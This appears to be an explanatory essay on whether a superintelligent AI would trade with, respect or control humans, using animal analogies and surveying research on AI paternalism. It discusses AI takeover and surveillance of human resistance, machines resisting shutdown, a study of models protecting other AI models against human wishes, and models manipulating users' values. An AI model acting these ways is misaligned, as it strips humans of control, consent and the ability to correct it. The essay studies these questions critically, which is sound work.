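When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, asks in an essay why they don't. She argues that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into cracks, and that nobody can force them to do it. She therefore rejects the usual explanation that ants have nothing people want, or nothing people couldn't simply take.

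By her rough estimate, a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, so $5 of sugar would keep them well fed. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 g a day from a carcass, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Both sides could gain if ants cleaned in exchange for sugar, but people cannot tell ants what they want done or that they would pay for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier.

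An AI could talk to people, so communication would not be an obstacle. Grace adds that the two sides would not have to share many ideas. If ants understood just that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both they and the householder would be better off.

Because people can speak and bargain, an AI would not need some of the controls that people use on animals. American officials shoot barred owls partly because the owls cannot agree to stay out of the spotted owls' forest. A person can agree to stay off a piece of land, and a keeper who trusted the promise would not need a fence. An AI could also ask people what they want, though their answers would be a less reliable guide to what they will do, because people lie and change their minds.

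### Why speech may not be enough

One reply to Grace is that people would trade with ants only if four conditions held:

1. People could communicate with them cheaply.
2. The ants kept their promises.
3. The ants could do some useful jobs reliably.
4. No technology could do those jobs with fewer resources.

Humans would meet the first and third conditions, and usually the second. They would probably fail the fourth eventually, because an advanced AI could design a machine to do any job with less upkeep than a person needs. Grace accepts that humans will eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. But she points out that AI may become very powerful before it can do everything better than people, so people might have niche uses for a while.

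Even useful workers are not always in a position to bargain. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains this with David Ricardo's original example of trade. In the example, England needs 100 hours to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If England makes both units of cloth and Portugal both units of wine, they need fewer hours to produce the same amount:

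| | Hours to make one unit of each | Hours after specialising |
|---|---|---|
| England | 220 | 200 |
| Portugal | 170 | 160 |

Both countries gain because either could refuse the deal and go back to making everything itself. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would probably divide the work in the same way, but he could keep all 30 hours saved. Horses were like the conquered Portuguese. They worked for people without having agreed to it, and they could not opt out when cars replaced them.

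Dogs can communicate with their keepers better than most animals can. They follow commands, ask for walks and learn that a trick earns a biscuit. Owners still decide nearly everything, and people have bred dogs for cooperation over generations. Being able to talk would improve a dog's life, but it would not by itself give the dog bargaining power.

People would have the most bargaining power while an AI still needed them. They could offer to cooperate in exchange for a promise of good treatment later, but they would need a way to check that the AI would keep the promise once it had nothing to lose by breaking it. The AI might have doubts about people too, because if it offered to spare those who left their land, some would take the offer as an insult and devote themselves to sabotage.

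### Agreeing to things beyond human understanding

The ant comparison looks less hopeful in a chapter by Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* A computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, he imagines that ants had somehow managed to make humans serve them. Each of seven short "memoirs" by an ant-serving human tries a different arrangement:

| What humans do for the ants | What happens |
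|---|---|
| They do jobs the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. | A disease kills many ants, and the humans have never studied disease. |
| They seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters. | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies so that they can kill more. |
| They do the familiar jobs but study in their spare time. | They identify a fungus that is killing the ants, and carry on with the familiar jobs. |
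| They only give information. | They can point out food, but cannot explain infection to an ant. |
| They act only in ways that ants can recognise. | They lead infected ants away, but may not develop an antifungal drug. |
| They protect the ants but never alter an anthill. | They fill other planets with laboratories to keep the ants safe, and the ants stay on Earth. |
| They do what the ants would want if they understood everything. | A council argues about what that is, and sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light. |

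Conitzer assumes that each arrangement works as intended, so the humans never rebel. But humans' best options involve ideas that ants cannot have, and a superintelligence might likewise have options that people have no concepts for. Nobody can give an example, because anyone who could describe one would have the concept.

This is compatible with Grace's argument, since a deal about honey needs far less understanding than a decision about the future of a species. People could accept many of an AI's offers by judging the results, much as patients trust surgeons. But if they could not understand the result itself, as the ants cannot understand the fast journey, their consent would mean very little.

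Consent can replace paternalism only where people understand what they are agreeing to. Otherwise, the AI would have to rely on its own judgement. Conitzer remarks that if the council decided to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

He considers the more hopeful possibility that people could follow an AI's reasoning with enough time and help, since language and culture let them keep learning. He finds this fairly plausible but sees no reason to be confident, and notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. Ants have nothing like a library, so comparing humans to ants may exaggerate how little humans would understand.

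### Animals that can refuse

Some keepers already let animals refuse certain procedures. Many zoos use food to train animals to cooperate in their own medical care. An elephant, for example, learns to rest its foot on a bar so that a keeper across a barrier can trim the foot, and the elephant can walk away. Susan Lambeth and colleagues (2006) studied 128 captive chimpanzees. They found that those that offered a leg for an anaesthetic injection had lower white blood cell counts and blood sugar than those injected against their will, which suggests less stress.

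In Norway, Cecilie Mejdell and colleagues (2016) taught 23 horses to touch one of three symbols on a board, meaning "blanket on", "blanket off" or "no change", so people could ask the horses what they wanted instead of guessing. The horses tended to ask for a blanket in cold, wet weather and to go without one on warm days.

However, the keepers decide which questions to ask, and the board had no symbol for opening the gate. If a chimpanzee refuses an injection it needs, staff can still sedate it with a dart. These animals have influence because their keepers want to know what they prefer, and a keeper who no longer cared could stop using the board.

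### Elephants in court

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, asked the New York courts to release Happy, an Asian elephant, from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. Happy had passed a test in which she seemed to recognise herself in a mirror. The group relied on habeas corpus, a procedure that lets a court free someone from unlawful detention.

In June 2022, the state's highest court rejected the request five to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve good care, but held that habeas corpus protects only human beings. It also worried about how a ruling for Happy would affect people who own pets and farm animals. In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar case about five elephants at Cheyenne Mountain Zoo, because an elephant is not a person under the state's habeas corpus law.

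The elephants had no say in either case. A group that wanted them moved spoke for them, while the zoos said the elephants were already well looked after. The cases are weak evidence about what would happen if elephants could talk, but they show that a court can accept most of an advocate's claims about an animal's mind and still leave the animal where it is because of its legal status.

People who could speak have lost for similar reasons. Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom, and in 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled that he could not sue in federal court because Black Americans could not be citizens. But habeas corpus has also freed people whom the law treated as property, as Rowan Wilson, a dissenting judge in Happy's case, pointed out. Speaking helped them because a judge was willing to listen and could make the owner obey. Speech would give people much less power over a superintelligence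 that no court could overrule.

### Knowing that one is kept

A person in captivity can suffer in ways that most animals probably cannot. A prisoner knows that life is going on outside and may lie awake thinking about the years ahead. People can also feel humiliated by a comfortable life if they know that someone else controls it. Because people understand their situation, many kinds of control would harm them more than they would harm animals, even if the fence and the food were the same.

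Understanding a restriction sometimes makes it easier to bear, too. A person in quarantine can know why the door is locked and when it will open, whereas a dog in a boarding kennel cannot know that its owner will be back on Sunday. An AI could help people in this way by explaining its restrictions honestly and setting an end date, but not if it could justify them only by its own convenience.

People who had governed themselves before living under a superintelligence could compare the two ways of life from memory. Their grandchildren would have to rely on books and stories, and might see little reason to complain. Opposition might therefore decline each decade even if the superintelligence improved nothing.

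People can also organise resistance. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began a revolt that led to an independent Haiti in 1804. They outnumbered the white colonists by more than ten to one, and they could plan in secret. A superintelligence that could supervise everyone would overhear most such plans, so organising would make control harder but might not prevent it. An AI that was still unsure of its power might even respond to resistance by tightening control.

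### Whether the gorilla comparison assumes too much

The ability to oppose a keeper matters to an objection the writer Mike Brock raises in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026). He complains that podcast guests ask listeners to imagine being an animal before anyone has established what intelligence is. In his view, the gorilla illustrates helplessness but does not show which abilities would make humans helpless before a machine. The argument moves from being better at a task to being smarter in general, and then to pursuing a future of one's own choosing, until "several separate claims have been compressed into a comparative adjective".

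The comparison shows that a species can depend on a more capable one, but Brock is right that it cannot prove that an AI will have power over people. Anyone who uses it as a forecast has to explain separately how an AI would gain that power.

An AI would not have to be superior to people in every way. Conitzer describes one that is only much faster than people, or much better at engineering, and that could do enormous damage while still understanding less than they do about some things. An AI would not have to seize power either, if people had already handed over enough tasks to it.

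Brock also argues that software can pursue an outcome without caring about it, and that a machine can resist interruption without fearing death. This matters for how people should treat the machine, but much less for their own safety, because someone trying to switch it off would face the same resistance either way. Brock agrees that software connected to important systems can cause destruction.

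His question of how an AI would gain power over people who oppose it is harder to answer. Gorillas never organised against logging, so we can learn little from their history about how organised human opponents would fare. Much would depend on when people objected, since it is easier to take back a few tasks from an AI than a whole economy.

### Humans as makers and teachers

People are designing AI, and could try to build one that accepts being refused. This could reduce the need for control more than any of the other differences, because it affects the keeper's character as well as what it knows. The ability to design AI also makes people dangerous to the keeper, since they could build a rival.

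A superintelligence would not necessarily be grateful to people for making it. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town lists eight moral principles that a superintelligence might hold. One is special treatment for family, including one's makers. He gives it a low confidence rating because caring for offspring and parents may be a product of biology and human society.

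The writing that AI learns from could help more. It contains many arguments for respecting other people's choices, and many excuses for ignoring them. Van Belle suggests limiting hateful and violent material in the training data to the minimum an AI needs to understand the world. He thinks the internet makes people look worse than they are, since most human behaviour is decent and goes unreported.

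He is more confident in a principle he calls "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity. A superintelligence may one day face a successor far more capable than itself. If it hopes the successor will treat it well, it has a reason to treat humans well. It would be following the golden rule, but the benefit would come from the successor instead of from the humans.

Van Belle says that his principles have no empirical support and that his confidence ratings are subjective. The principle also has several weaknesses:

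- The AI's kindness to humans helps it only if the successor learns of it and cares. A successor with other values might admire the kindness and take the AI's computers anyway.
- An AI that prevented anyone from building a successor would have nothing to hope for or fear.
- Humans have had the same reason to be kind to animals since they began to worry about superintelligence, and they still farm pigs.
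- He is equally confident in another principle, that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of humans.

The principle's requirements would also depend on what the AI wanted for itself. If it wanted only to keep running, it might give people long lives and little else. If it wanted its successor to respect its decisions, the principle would give it a reason to respect people's decisions.

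### Testing how an AI treats weaker agents

Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), three IBM researchers, propose testing directly how an AI treats weaker beings. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, they call this the Shepherd Test, because a shepherd protects the flock and sometimes kills some of the animals. The test would examine whether an AI can care for weaker agents, control them, use them for its own ends and give a moral justification for what it does.

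In the main example, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that sometimes needs charging. The household robot earns rewards only for how well it runs the household. Researchers would watch whether it frees the cleaner when it gets stuck, shuts the pet out of rooms for no reason or leaves the toy broken to save effort. They would then ask it why it acted as it did.

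The test gives an AI four scores between 0 and 1:

| What the test measures | Score needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Use of weaker agents for the AI's own goals | Well above 0.5 |
| Control over what they do | Well above 0.5 |
| Priority on its own survival | Well above 0.5 |
| Care that brings the AI no direct benefit | Between a lower and an upper limit |

These criteria fit the test's purpose poorly. Bouneffouf and colleagues say that an AI that passed would see the ethical risks of "domesticating" humans and avoid them, yet it could pass only by extensively controlling and using weaker agents. An AI could also fail for caring too much. The moral justification, which they call crucial, isn't scored. As written, a pass would show that an AI could behave as people do towards livestock, so the test would be better for warning of danger than for certifying safety.

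Nobody ran the test for the paper, which is a conceptual proposal. The household example also leaves out the most important conflict here, between keeping a weaker agent safe and letting it do as it likes, because a toy robot has no plans of its own. A better version would include a weaker agent that understood a risk and wanted to take it anyway, and would record whether the AI warned it, argued with it or stopped it.

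Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) built HumanAgencyBench, a set of tests of how today's AI models treat their users' choices. The tests check, for example, whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user and avoids manipulating the user's values. The researchers found low to moderate support for human agency overall, and large differences between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of values. More capable models were not consistently better.

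In another experiment, which Van Belle cites, Potter and colleagues (2026) found signs that leading models put preserving other AI models above what humans wanted. This is worrying for anyone who hopes AIs will defer to people, though the models were protecting other AIs, not people. HumanAgencyBench is closer to the question of paternalism, but its simulated users were only asking for help. A model that leaves a decision to someone who can close the chat might behave differently towards someone who depends on it for food and shelter.
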